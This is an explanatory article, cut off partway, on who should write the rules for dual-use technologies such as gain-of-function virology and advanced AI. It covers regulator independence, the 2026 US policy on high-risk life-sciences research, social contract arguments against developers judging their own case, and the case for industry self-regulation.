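# Who should write the rules for dangerous dual-use technology: the independence of rule-setters from developers

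## What does it mean for rule-setters to be independent of developers?

Dual-use technology has valuable civilian uses but can also cause grave harm, through misuse or accident. Examples include nuclear power, research on dangerous viruses and advanced artificial intelligence. The companies and laboratories that develop such technology usually know more about it than any official does, and partly for that reason they have often written some of the rules that bind them. A rule-setter is independent to the extent that developers cannot steer its decisions through its appointments, its budget, the information it relies on or the careers of its staff. Few rule-setters are independent in all these respects.

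### Dual-use technology

The same centrifuges that enrich uranium to the few percent of uranium-235 that a typical power reactor needs can, with further passes, enrich it to the roughly 90% suitable for a bomb.

The best-known case in biology is an experiment on H5N1 bird flu, which the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch describes in an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Marc Lipsitch on Playing Pandemic Roulette in the Lab*. The virus had infected people only sporadically but had killed a large fraction of them. Researchers altered it until it spread easily through the air, to learn which features allow a flu virus to cause a pandemic so that scientists could recognise dangerous strains in nature. Lipsitch, a critic of such work, worries that a strain made this way could infect a laboratory worker and spread, that somebody could steal it, or that the research could teach others to make one. Biologists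 call experiments that give an organism a new ability "gain-of-function" research. Most of them are harmless, and the controversy is about the few that make a pathogen spread more easily or cause more disease.

An AI model that can find a security flaw in a program will find it for an owner who wants to fix it or an intruder who wants to break in.

Legal definitions tend to be narrower than this. According to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the EU's export-control regulation covers items, including software and technology, that have both civil and military uses. This definition works fairly well for deciding what a firm may ship abroad, but it leaves out accidents, such as a virus escaping through a torn glove, because they involve no military user. *Double-edged tech*, a brief from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, points out that US policy on pathogen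 research has used a broader definition that includes threats to public health, crops, animals and the environment. The brief also explains that AI fits the export-control model badly because export controls cover specific uses of specific items, and nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, applied the label "dual-use" to large AI models anyway, while the EU's AI Act avoids the term.

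The broad sense is better for deciding who should write the rules, because people who live near a laboratory have as much reason to care about a leak as about a theft.

### Three roles and five tasks

A developer is the company, laboratory or research group that builds the technology. A user is anyone who uses it, which can include a government or its armed forces. A rule-setter decides what developers and users may do. One organisation can fill more than one of these roles. For example, a government that buys an AI model for its army is a user and may also be writing the law on the model's use.

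The familiar word "regulator" does not quite match any of them. In the OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), a study by the intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, a regulator is a body with statutory powers to license, approve, inspect and enforce. Ministries and parliaments decide the policy that those powers serve. Much of what people call regulation is therefore the application of rules that somebody else has made, and it helps to split governing into five tasks:

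- setting the acceptable risk, that is, deciding how much danger people must live with and for what benefit
- writing the technical standard that turns this decision into filters, tests and thresholds
- checking whether developers and users comply
- deciding disputes about what the rules require
- punishing breaches

Setting the acceptable risk and writing the technical standard are rule-setting proper. The other tasks apply the rules.

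Suppose a laboratory near a town wants to make a flu virus more transmissible to test vaccines. Its own safety committee might do all five tasks: decide that the experiment is worth the risk, write the containment procedure, inspect the rooms, hear researchers' appeals against inspection findings, and suspend anyone who breaks the procedure. Or the agency that funds the laboratory might set the acceptable risk and punish breaches by withdrawing funding, while the committee does the other three tasks. Or five separate bodies might do one task each. A parliament would set a ceiling on the yearly chance of an escape, a standards institute would specify the air filters needed to stay below it, an inspectorate would check the laboratory, a tribunal would hear appeals, and a court would impose fines. In all three arrangements, an official could truthfully tell the town that the laboratory operates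 under strict rules.

Real arrangements are usually mixtures. On July 20, 2026, the federal government issued the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which covers experiments of this kind. It divides the tasks roughly as follows.

| Task | Question in the invented laboratory | Who answers it under the U.S. government policy |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the acceptable risk | May anyone make this virus spread more easily? | The policy bars federal money for "dangerous" gain-of-function work; the funding agency decides on borderline projects |
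| Writing the technical standard | Which safeguards, and which changes to the experiment? | The lead researcher and a review committee at the research institution draft a plan for each borderline project |
| Checking compliance | Does the laboratory keep to them? | The researcher continuously, the institution's committee at least once a year; a federal review body may audit up to 25% of the declarations that a project is not dangerous |
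| Deciding disputes | Does this strain fall under the ban? | No separate appeals body; the federal review body recommends and the funding agency decides |
| Punishing breaches | What happens if it did? | Federal agencies can withdraw funding and exclude offenders from life-sciences grants for up to five years |

Under the 2026 US policy, researchers themselves make the first judgement, in writing, on whether their project counts as dangerous. The federal body that reviews borderline projects is called the "independent third-party review body", and its members must confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, but the agencies that fund the research set it up and can reject its advice. A policy drafted in 2024 separated oversight from funding even less. According to Reason (2025), it left funding agencies such as the National Institutes of Health to decide which experiments deserved tougher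 scrutiny, and oversight from outside the funding department would take an act of Congress. The 2026 policy also binds only institutions that receive federal money, so it would merely encourage a laboratory funded entirely by private investors to comply, although separate federal rules on listed pathogens might still apply.

The division into tasks also helps clarify scientists' dispute over whether anyone regulates virology. In February 2025 the journal *Cell* published work by virologists in China who had grown a newly found relative of the deadly MERS coronavirus in human airway cells, two levels below the strictest containment. After other virologists objected, a spokesperson for the journal replied that such safety decisions rest with the lead scientist and the institution, and that the researchers had broken no rule. The molecular biologist Alina Chan, who recounts the episode in La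 Nación's *Advertencia de una experta*, wants someone outside the research to set and enforce a binding standard. The virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026), in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, a satirical piece with a serious preface, objects that institutions, local authorities and federal agencies already regulate the field and do not allow catastrophic risks. Both can be largely right, because several authorities may check how a laboratory handles its viruses while the person who wants to study a new one still chooses how much risk to take with it. Rasmussen's description of daily practice does not settle who makes that choice, and the *Cell* episode suggests that sometimes the researcher does.

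Debates about AI also fail to separate writing rules from checking compliance with them. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) points out that Boeing does not decide alone whether its planes are ready to fly, that drug companies do not get the final say on their trial results, and that public companies do not certify their own accounts. These are all examples of checking, and an auditor can be independent of a company while still applying accounting rules that the company's industry drafted.

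Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* is more careful on this point. Fathom campaigns for private inspectors under government licence, and it wants the builder, the tester and the standard-setter to be three separate entities. According to the paper, a draft bill that two members of Congress released in June 2026 and a framework from the AI developer Anthropic would both have a federal centre set the safety outcomes models must achieve. A proposal from OpenAI, a rival developer, would have the centre set only the audit method. Under that proposal, the government would decide how to measure the danger, but someone else would decide how much is too much.

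### Four kinds of independence

A rule-setter can be independent of developers in four ways. It is independent in appointment if developers cannot choose its head or have that person removed, and in money if its budget does not depend on their goodwill. It is independent in information if it can learn what it needs to know without relying on the developers' own accounts, and in career prospects if its staff are not hoping for their next job from the firms they judge.

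The best figures on these matters come from economic regulators, which oversee sectors such as energy, water, transport and telecommunications. They are only a rough guide to bodies that deal with viruses or AI models, although the OECD holds that any regulator can face the same problems of influence. The OECD's summary of findings covers 48 regulators in 26 countries. The executive branch appointed the head of most of them, and only eight used a search committee to find a new chair. Some 88% received their budget one year at a time, which gives whoever controls it a yearly chance to show displeasure. More than half did not restrict the jobs professional staff could take before or after their service.

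A regulator's source of funding does not by itself determine its independence. The OECD considers that a regulator funded by industry fees can remain independent of the industry if the law sets a sensible method for calculating them. A regulator funded by taxes can still have its budget cut after an unwelcome decision. Restrictions on later employment can deter specialists from joining a regulator, for example if they could not work in the industry for two years after leaving. The OECD suggests paying people during the waiting period.

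A body can have one kind of independence without the others because each depends on a different arrangement. An inspectorate in the town near the invented laboratory might have a head who serves a fixed seven-year term on a salary from general taxation. The laboratory could not dismiss that person or cut the budget. But if the laboratory supplied the genetic data, and the only people who could interpret them had trained there and hoped to return, the inspectorate would still depend on the laboratory for information and its staff would depend on it for their careers. The review committees under the 2026 policy have nearly the opposite problem. Their five or more members must have the expertise to review the work and no conflict of interest in the project, but the institution whose grant is at stake chooses them.

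Formal separation is the easiest kind of independence to see, and its absence can be a real defect. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2017 that the programme overseeing laboratories with hazardous pathogens was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversaw. The two federal departments that run the programme have laboratories of their own. But a regulator inside a ministry can be more independent in practice than one in a separate body, according to The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (2016), because pressure also comes from finances, staff conduct and the timing of elections.

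Independence from developers is separate from independence from politicians, and a body can gain one by giving up the other. Independent rule-setters can still talk to developers. The OECD considers contact between regulators and industry inevitable and desirable, and is concerned only about undue influence. The extreme form of undue influence is regulatory capture, in which regulated firms turn regulation away from the public interest and toward their own.

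### Legitimacy, effectiveness and acceptance

Suppose the invented laboratory's safety committee is very good. It has been responsible for all five tasks for thirty years, nothing has escaped, and the town is content. It is still fair to ask what entitles the committee to decide how much danger the town should live with.

Who should write the rules is a question about legitimacy, the right to make rules that others have reason to accept as binding, whether or not each rule is the best one. Effectiveness means good results, such as fewer accidents or more useful vaccines. Public acceptance means that people trust the arrangement, or at least tolerate it. An arrangement can easily have one of these without the others. A newly elected parliament may have every right to set the rules and then set them so badly that accidents increase. The residents of a town may trust a committee because they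 have never heard about the near misses. Thirty years without an accident are evidence of effectiveness, but weak evidence if even a careless laboratory would probably have avoided the feared accident for that long.

Any proposal about who should write the rules has to face all three tests, and evidence that it passes one isn't automatically evidence that it passes another. Neither an opinion poll nor a good safety record can establish a right to rule, although a body that keeps failing to prevent disasters will struggle to defend its claim to authority.

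Social contract theory is an old family of views about legitimacy in political philosophy. It justifies coercive rules by what the people bound by them agree to, would agree to, or could not reasonably reject. In arguments about who may rule, it is also called contract theory, a name economists use for the design of contracts between parties who know different things, such as an insurer and a driver.

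### Why knowledge and stake go together

The people who know most about a dangerous technology generally have the most to gain from being allowed to continue their work. A virologist who engineered a flu strain knows better than anyone how it behaves, but also depends on the experiment for grants and reputation. An engineer at an AI company knows what a new model did in testing and may own shares in the company. This is a problem even when both are honest, because someone who has spent ten years on a line of research is likely to think well of its benefits.

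Even a government that writes its own rule relies on experts in the field. Under the U.S. government policy, an experiment has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if scientists with the relevant expertise would generally expect that outcome with more than trivial likelihood, so the scope of the government's ban depends on virologists' judgement.

Informed outsiders are easier to find in some fields than in others. In biology, Lipsitch is an expert with no stake in the H5N1 experiments, and the virologists who objected to the *Cell* study had not carried it out. Such outsiders exist because biologists publish their methods. They are scarcer where companies keep their models and test results private.

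The importance of expertise also varies with the task. It matters most in writing the technical standard, since a town's residents cannot work out which air filter stops a flu virus. It matters much less in setting the acceptable risk, because knowing how a virus spreads gives a scientist no special authority over how much danger people living near the laboratory should bear. The public's representatives could therefore choose the level of risk and leave the means to experts, but these decisions are hard to separate in practice because technical choices can change the risk. If the laboratory's engineers write a standard that requires a filter test once a year instead of once a month, a leak can go unnoticed for eleven months longer, which raises the risk to the town. No parliament would have voted for that change, and a ministry without its own engineers would probably not notice it.

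## Why does social contract theory object to people writing rules for their own case?

When engineers choose a yearly filter test, even expert ones, they save their laboratory money while their neighbours bear the risk. Since the seventeenth century, social contract theorists have objected to letting a person with a stake in an outcome decide it for everyone.

Social contract theorists give different reasons, and a developer could answer some of them more easily than others. If the problem is only that people with a stake in the outcome tend to judge badly, an unusually honest developer might be fit to write the rules. But honesty would not help if the objection is that nobody may bind other people by a private choice.

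### Hobbes and Locke on judging one's own case

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes asks how people could live at peace without a government. He argues in chapter 15 that people will disagree about what somebody did and whether it broke a rule, and that the quarrel will continue unless both sides agree to accept a third person's decision. Hobbes presumes that everyone acts for their own benefit, so "no man is a fit arbitrator in his own cause". Even if one party were unbiased and perfectly fit to judge, he adds, the other party is an equal and could claim the same right, so the quarrel would remain unsettled. Hobbes also excludes outsiders who would gain money, honour or pleasure from one side's victory. He compares the expected gain to a bribe and thinks that nobody has to trust a judge who stands to receive it. A university safety committee is in roughly this position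 if rejecting a project would lose the university a large grant, even if no committee member works on the project.

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes calls promises that nobody enforces mere words (chapter 17). For people to keep an agreement, he argues, the penalty for breaking it must exceed what they expect to gain by doing so (chapter 15). He adds that someone bound only to himself is not bound, because whoever can impose the obligation can also lift it (chapter 26). By this reasoning, a company that publishes a limit on its own AI models but keeps the power to rewrite it has only told the public what it currently intends.

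Under Hobbes's theory, a developer could still draft the rules. He held that a law gets its force from whoever has the authority to keep it in force now, rather than from whoever first made it. A government could therefore adopt a company's safety standard word for word as law. But the developer could not judge its own compliance or keep the power to repeal the rules. It also could not control how they are interpreted, because Hobbes warns that a crafty interpreter can become the real legislator.

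In his *Second Treatise* (1689), John Locke shared Hobbes's worry about people judging their own cases but rejected his solution, an absolute ruler above the law. Locke writes in section 13 that a man unjust enough to injure his brother will hardly be just enough to convict himself. Sections 124 to 126 list what people lack without a government: a settled law accepted by common consent, an impartial judge with the authority to apply it, and the power to carry out the judgment. A developer could write a clear law, but others would still have to consent to it. The developer could not impartially judge a complaint against itself, and it has no power to enforce a rule against a competitor.

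Locke's remedy, in section 87, is for members of a society to give up their private judgment and make the community the umpire, under standing rules that are the same for everyone. Absolute rule does not provide this remedy, because subjects with a complaint against the ruler have no common judge to appeal to. Locke compares people who set up such a ruler to people who protect themselves from polecats and foxes but let lions eat them.

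Locke wanted lawmakers to be bound by the rules they wrote. In section 138 of the Second Treatise, he trusts assemblies whose members go back to living under the laws they have passed, and he worries about a permanent assembly that comes to see its interest as distinct from everyone else's. Developers could argue that they resemble the first kind of assembly, because the staff of an AI company would suffer in an AI disaster like anybody else and so have a reason to write safe rules. But they may also own shares that the rest of the community does not, which would give them the distinct interest Locke feared. In section 143, he adds that people who both make and execute the laws may be tempted to exempt themselves and suit the law to their private advantage.

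Locke is stricter than Hobbes about delegation. In section 141, he argues that the people gave the legislature the power to make laws, not to make other lawmakers. Taken literally, this would forbid a statute requiring AI companies to follow whatever standards the industry adopts next year. It would also forbid much of what modern regulatory agencies do, and few people now take it literally. A weaker version, which is easier to defend, is that a parliament may adopt a developer's text after reading it but should not promise in advance to accept whatever developers write.

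Both philosophers were thinking mainly of judges, and deciding a dispute is a different task from setting a standard. James Madison, a drafter of the US Constitution, connected the two in Federalist No. 10, which the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2012) discusses in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*. Madison argued that many important laws in effect decide the rights of large groups of citizens, and that legislators are often parties to the causes they decide. A rule on how much danger a laboratory may impose on a town decides between the laboratory and the town, so the objection to judging one's own case seems to apply to writing such a rule too.

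### A release decision in figures

A developer's interest can greatly change the rule it would choose. In an invented example, a company can gain $2 billion by releasing a product early, but if the release goes badly wrong, the disaster costs society a total of $400 billion. The company is worth $20 billion, so it cannot lose more than that, whatever a court orders.

Let *p* be the probability of disaster. The company expects to lose *p* × $20 billion, so with a $2 billion gain it breaks even at a risk of 10%. If the whole $400 billion loss is counted against the same gain, the break-even risk falls to 0.5%. That threshold is too strict, because it ignores how early release benefits other people. If customers and patients gain another $6 billion, the total benefit is $8 billion and the break-even risk is 2%.

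| Risk of disaster | Company's expected result | Company's gain minus the whole loss | All benefits minus the whole loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +$1.9 billion | $0 | +$6 billion |
| 2% | +$1.6 billion | −$6 billion | $0 |
| 5% | +$1 billion | −$18 billion | −$12 billion |
| 10% | $0 | −$38 billion | −$32 billion |

At any risk between 2% and 10%, releasing is in the company's interest but bad for society as a whole. This can happen even if nobody in the company lies or miscalculates. Economists call a firm in this position "judgment-proof" because a court cannot collect more than the firm has.

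A lawsuit after a disaster may not meet Hobbes's condition that punishment must outweigh the gain from the offence. A company that stands to gain $2 billion from an early release would lose $20 billion in a disaster, but at a 5% risk its expected loss is only $1 billion. A certain fine of $3 billion for releasing too early would outweigh the gain, but someone would have to decide in advance which releases are too early. The company would prefer to set the limit at a 10% risk of disaster, and the public at 2%.

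The example assumes that everyone knows the risk, that waiting removes it, and that the benefits arrive whether or not the disaster happens. It also assumes that the company cares only about expected money and would lose everything in a disaster. If half of all such firms escaped liability, the company's break-even risk would double to 20%. But executives may also fear prison or disgrace, and they may not want to hurt anyone. Compulsory insurance could make the company bear more of the loss, if an insurer would cover it. A rival might release a similar product anyway, and then waiting would reduce the risk by less than the example assumes.

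The company would instead be too cautious if other people gained more than $38 billion, because the break-even risk for everyone together would then exceed 10%. A vaccine maker that captures only a small part of its vaccine's value could be in this position. The example therefore shows only that the level of risk that suits developers can be far from the level that suits everyone, not that developers always choose too much risk.

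It also assigns a monetary value to deaths and adds up gains and losses regardless of who they fall on. A 1% risk passes the 2% test even if one town bears the whole loss and all the benefits go elsewhere. Several later contract theorists would not accept adding up gains and losses this way.

### Kant and the honest developer

Suppose the company's directors put their shares out of mind and sincerely apply the 2% line. Hobbes's point about bias no longer applies to them, but an argument from Immanuel Kant still does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*, Kant believed that every rational being has an innate right to freedom and a duty to join others under a social contract to secure it. In the Doctrine of Right (1797) he argues roughly as follows:

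1. Each person has a right to be independent of other people's choices, as far as this is compatible with the same independence for everyone.
2. A rule backed by force limits what people may choose.
3. If the rule comes from one party's will alone, everyone else is subject to that party's choice, and no private person has that standing over an equal.
4. Only a will that includes everybody bound by the rule can therefore make it law. Kant calls this the united will of the people.

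Kant thought that even well-meaning people would disagree about what is right, and that none of them would have to defer to another's opinion, so his argument does not depend on people being selfish. He adds that people may wrong others when they decide for them, but cannot wrong themselves when they decide about their own affairs. A mountaineering club may therefore write its own rules on ropes as long as only its members climb on them, but a laboratory whose virus can leave the building would also be deciding for people outside it.

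The objection seems to apply to governments too, since some particular person has to draft each law. In *Force and Freedom*, a study of Kant's political philosophy, Arthur Ripstein (2009) calls this the problem of unilateral choice, because somebody must make a choice whenever people formulate, apply or enforce a law. The usual Kantian answer relies on the idea of a public office, whose holder may use its powers only for purposes that public law has fixed. A company director holds an office too, but the owners and the company's charter fix its purposes. Kant's argument therefore requires a rule-setter to have a public mandate, which a developer does not have merely by being a developer. An engineer on leave from a company could serve on a public standards body, provided that she stopped pursuing the company's purposes.

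Kant's standard is easier to meet than it sounds. In an essay of 1793, he treated the social contract as an idea of reason rather than an actual agreement. A law meets the standard if the whole people could have agreed to it, even if nobody asked them. A sensible safety rule could pass that test whoever drafted it, but developers lack the authority to impose it.

### Rawls, Scanlon and Pettit

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), made the imagined agreement more precise. He asks which principles people would choose in an "original position", behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their class, talents and place in society, so that they cannot tailor the principles to their own position. Someone who might turn out to be either the company's founder or a resident downwind would not choose the 10% line.

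People behind Rawls's veil of ignorance can still have scientific knowledge. Rawls describes several stages, and when people choose particular laws, they know the general facts about their society but not their own position in it. Such a rule-setter would understand virology thoroughly without knowing whether she was a virologist. No real person meets this standard. A developer could come closer by selling shares or letting outsiders choose among several drafts, but it would still know that it is the developer, and other people could not check how hard it had tried to set that knowledge aside.

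Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi disagreed about how cautious people would be behind the veil. Harsanyi thought they would assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise average welfare. If money measures welfare, this gives the 2% line. Rawls thought people who could not reliably estimate their chances, and who might face intolerable outcomes, would protect themselves against the worst one. He meant this for the basic institutions of a society, so applying it to a single product release is a stretch. Still, the probability of a disaster is often unknown, and a cautious chooser might then insist on a risk much lower than 2%.

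T. M. Scanlon does not use the veil in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He argues that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed and unforced agreement. People know who they are and compare objections one at a time. Unlike the sum in the example, Scanlon's test does not let many small gains to customers add up to outweigh one person's grave objection. Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. If each resident's objection shrinks with the probability of harm, a tiny risk may be acceptable, but if the objection keeps the full weight of the harm that somebody will eventually suffer, many ordinary activities, including driving, become hard to justify.

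Scanlon was explaining right and wrong in general, not who may govern. A developer could write a rule that passes his test, since the test concerns the rule's content. But residents might still reject the further principle that developers always decide how much danger others bear, if a workable alternative would give residents a say. Scanlon's test also protects developers, who could object to a principle that lets badly informed outsiders stop useful work without giving reasons.

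Philip Pettit belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which is related to contract theory but starts from the relation between master and slave. In *Republicanism* (1997) he defines domination as being subject to someone's power to interfere at will. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master could stop being kind. A town whose laboratory has behaved perfectly for thirty years is in a similar position if the laboratory could relax its rules without asking anyone. To escape domination, the people affected need enough control over the rule-setter to contest a decision and have it changed. A developer could accept such control, but it would then be drafting rules for others to approve.

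Pettit's argument explains why self-written rules can be objectionable before anything has gone wrong. But it may apply too broadly, since almost every citizen is exposed to somebody's discretion, including that of inspectors and judges. One reply is that citizens control these officials through elections and appeals, though this is more convincing in some countries than in others.

### What it costs to ask everyone

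Getting everyone's agreement takes time, and a rule can arrive too late to protect people. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock turned this into a calculation in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They ask how many people, *k*, in a group of *N* should have to agree before the group acts, and they identify two costs that depend on *k*.

External costs are the losses a person expects from decisions that others make against that person's wishes. They are highest when any single member can act for the group, and they fall to zero when all *N* members must agree (*k* = *N*), because everyone then has a veto. Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement. They rise with *k*, steeply near unanimity, when each remaining person can demand concessions in return for agreeing. The best rule minimises the sum of the two costs. Simple majority has no special status, and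 the best *k* varies with the kind of decision.

A developer that writes its own rules is near the low end of the scale, where decisions are easy to make but could greatly harm everyone else. This may be reasonable for the format of a test report, where a bad decision hurts outsiders very little. But a wide group should have to agree on how much pandemic risk is acceptable, even if the process is slow, because a bad decision could do so much harm to outsiders. In the release example, a delay that lost the whole $8 billion would still be worthwhile if the risk were above 2%.

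Buchanan and Tullock also explain how people could consent to rules they did not vote for. Everyone might agree, at the constitutional stage, that a small committee should handle some routine matters. Developers could sit on that committee, or even make up all of it, if the people exposed to its decisions had reason to expect little harm from them. The theory does not entitle developers to appoint themselves. It also barely accounts for unequal stakes, because the count *k* includes a person who might lose a few dollars and a person who might lose a life as one vote each. If everyone had a veto, the company would have one too and could block any rule it disliked.

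### Vermeule's case against the maxim

Vermeule calls the legal rule against judging one's own case, *nemo iudex in sua causa*, a misleading half-truth. The leading English precedent, Bonham's Case (1610), concerned experts who policed their own field. A college of physicians could fine or imprison people who practised medicine without its licence, and it received part of the fines. Chief Justice Edward Coke objected that its officers were judges, ministers and parties at once. But in Withrow v. Larkin (1975), the US Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate doctors, bring charges against them and then decide the charges. Agencies that combine these functions are common in modern government.

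Vermeule argues that sometimes no impartial judge exists. If a court does not decide the limits of its own power, the legislature does, and it has its own interest in the matter. He also argues that politicians may undermine an impartial body after creating it. In 2011 Arizona's governor and state senate removed the head of an independent commission that drew electoral districts, and the governor accused her of bias.

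In other cases an impartial judge is available, but the drawbacks of using one are too great. Players in the early rounds of a local tennis tournament call their own lines because referees are expensive. An impartial judge may know less, since people with a stake in a decision have the strongest reason to learn about it. Letting outsiders decide can also threaten an institution's independence. Members of the US Congress vote on their own pay because delegates at the constitutional convention feared that whoever paid the legislators would control them. Impartial judges may lack what Vermeule calls energy, the willingness to act at all. Madison's system of checks and balances relies on ambitious officials to defend their own institutions, so it sets biased people against one another instead of trying to make them neutral. Some people hope for a similar effect when a developer's contract limits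 what a government may do with an AI model.

Vermeule concludes that designers should add safeguards against bias until the next one would do more harm than good, which seldom means adding as many as possible. This shows that a developer's conflict of interest is a drawback to weigh against others, and does not by itself settle who should write the rules.

Vermeule's argument helps developers less than it appears to, because most of his examples are public bodies whose members face elections, appointment by rivals, or review by a court. Voters can see when legislators raise their own pay, and one delegate at the convention, Roger Sherman, expected legislators to set it too low. But people outside a company may be unable to see how it judged the risk of an unreleased product. The tennis players have an incentive to be fair because each can retaliate, which a town cannot do against a laboratory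 that endangers it. Even among the players, Vermeule notes, self-serving calls become more frequent as the match nears its end.

Vermeule worries that excluding developers sacrifices expertise, but less is also lost by excluding them from deciding how much risk is acceptable than from writing the technical standard, and they can still report what they know to whoever decides. Someone who wants developers to decide the acceptable risk would have to show that this reporting fails, or that the available governments are even more biased.

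### Does knowing better give a right to rule?

Joseph Raz offers developers a more direct argument that does not depend on consent. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he proposes the "service conception" of authority. One person normally has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following the first person's directives than by deciding alone. A driver who follows a traffic engineer's speed limit is probably safer than one who estimates the safe speed at every bend. The directive should reflect the driver's own reasons, and the driver should then follow it rather than treat it as one more reason to weigh.

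Authority of this kind varies with the person and the subject. Raz thought an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, because she would do no better by following it. AI engineers could say the same about a ministry that does not understand their models. They might add that smaller companies would handle dangerous models more safely by following the engineers' rules than the ministry's.

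Raz's test covers bias as well as knowledge, though, because it measures how well a directive tracks the right reasons. In the release example, suppose the true risk is 5%. The company knows this exactly, applies its 10% line, and releases the product at an expected net cost to everyone of $12 billion. A public body whose estimate is wrong by a factor of two in either direction would put the risk between 2.5% and 10%, which is above its 2% line, and would correctly refuse. If the true risk is 1.5%, the same body might estimate 3% and wrongly stop a release worth a net $2 billion. In these two cases, the company's wrong threshold leads to a more expensive mistake than the public body's wrong estimate. Competence still matters, because a public body whose estimates were wrong by a factor of twenty could do worse than the company.

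Raz also said in later work that authority is justified only where acting well is more important than deciding for oneself. Most people would rather have the correct dose of a medicine than choose it themselves, but they may not feel the same about how much danger to accept for their children in exchange for faster medical progress.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues against rule by experts. He calls it the expert/boss fallacy to infer that people have authority over others because they know better. A guest who knows more about nutrition than his host does not thereby gain the right to plan her meals. Estlund argues that justifying coercion requires reasons that every reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. They may also suspect that the experts have something else in common that distorts their judgement, even if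 nobody can identify it. At AI companies, one such source of distortion is easy to identify, because many of the experts own shares.

Hobbes had made a similar point in chapter 26 of *Leviathan*. He wrote that philosophers' opinions, however true, are not law without public authority, and he expressly included his own book.

Estlund defends democracy partly because he expects it to make better decisions than chance would, so a legislature that did no better than chance would lose part of its claim to obedience. His argument is also weaker where hardly anyone disputes the expertise, as with a virologist's knowledge of how flu spreads. Raz and Estlund disagree more about principle than about what should happen to a developer's draft. Either could let experts write much of the technical standard, but Raz would judge the arrangement by how well people act under it, while Estlund would still ask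 who had authorised it.

### People who never agreed

Hardly anyone has explicitly consented to a government. Locke argued that people consent tacitly by living in a country and enjoying its protection, provided that they may leave. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, doubt that tacit consent works when people cannot avoid the systems that govern them. They compare Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and the libertarian Robert Nozick on three forms of legitimacy and three kinds of consent, then apply the comparison to AI in public administration, such as welfare decisions and policing. They find that current practice falls short under all five theories, for different reasons. Rousseau wanted citizens to make the law themselves, but few have any part in designing an algorithm. Rawls wanted justifications that all could accept, which a secret model cannot provide.

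Nozick is the friendliest of the five to developers. He thought authority came from voluntary agreements that respect property rights, and he denied that people may impose an arrangement on others on the grounds that those others would have agreed to it. On this view, a company may set whatever terms its willing customers accept. But the neighbours are not customers, and Chung and Schiff point out that many AI harms reach people who never made a transaction with anyone.

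Chung and Schiff's own proposal combines the theories, with a named authority legally responsible for each public AI system, reversible decisions where rights are at stake, citizen juries, independent audits and a practical alternative for people who want to avoid the system. These are sensible suggestions, but the theories behind them conflict, since Nozick rejects the hypothetical consent on which Rawls relies. Chung and Schiff also want to track legitimacy by surveying whether people find a system fair, but such surveys measure public acceptance, not legitimacy. Their cases concern governments that use AI to make decisions about citizens, so their findings apply only indirectly to companies that write safety rules. They do identify a problem that applies to both: the classic theorists wrote about states with borders and had little to say about private firms that exercise power across them.

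Future generations are harder still to include. They cannot vote, bargain, sue or punish, and Hobbes thought no covenant exists unless both sides accept it. Rawls tried to include them by hiding from the people behind the veil which generation they belong to. This helps with slow harms such as long-lived waste. Its implications are less clear for a disaster that would prevent later generations from existing, because nobody would be there to object. Scanlon's theory has the same problem. A critic of dangerous research may have to rely on other moral arguments here, for example that the loss of everything future people would have valued is bad even if it wrongs no one in particular.

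People in other countries can object to a government's rules, but usually no one has to listen to them. Locke held that independent governments are in a state of nature with one another, because a treaty between them does not create a common judge. A national parliament that sets the acceptable risk for a virus or an AI model is therefore judging its own case when that risk extends to people abroad. In the release example, suppose that all $8 billion of benefits stay in the company's home country and that $300 billion of the $400 billion loss would fall on other countries. A parliament that counted only its own citizens would compare $8 billion with $100 billion and accept a risk of up to 8%, even without any influence from the company. This is much closer to the company's 10% than to the 2% limit that results from counting everyone's benefits and losses.

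## What is the best case for rules written by developers, and how have such rules performed outside AI?

A parliament that is independent of industry can still set a bad limit on risk, so developers might write better rules than a government would. Supporters of self-regulation, in which firms or professionals write the rules that bind them, usually accept that it creates a conflict of interest, but think developers' knowledge, speed and reach outweigh that conflict.

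### The case for self-regulation

Developers and their colleagues tend to discover hazards before anyone else. In 1971 Paul Berg, a genetics researcher at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium whose common strains live in the human gut. The virus could make human cells cancerous in a laboratory dish. Microbiologists who heard about the plan urged Berg to drop it, and he did in early 1972, according to *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010). Most of the early genetic engineers had trained as biochemists or molecular biologists and knew little about preventing infection, so the profession as a whole knew more about the danger than the people who wanted to do the experiments.

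Rules for a new technology also need frequent revision. A committee of practitioners can rewrite a procedure in weeks, while amending a statute may take years. In the 1970s, leading geneticists worried that a frightened public would push Congress or regulators into sweeping restrictions that would be hard to change.

An industry can spread its own code to other countries, while a national law usually applies only within one. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of Responsible Care, the industry's safety and environmental programme.

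Supporters also expect firms to comply more readily with rules they helped to write. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, explain how this could happen even without formal penalties. Managers who negotiate a code may come to believe in it. At industry meetings they learn which safety practices work, and a chief executive with badly run plants has to face chief executives from other firms. Firms have a motive to apply this pressure because the public often blames the whole industry for one firm's accident. Nash studied the environmental codes of US trade associations and found that the codes had emerged only in industries that citizens and government distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

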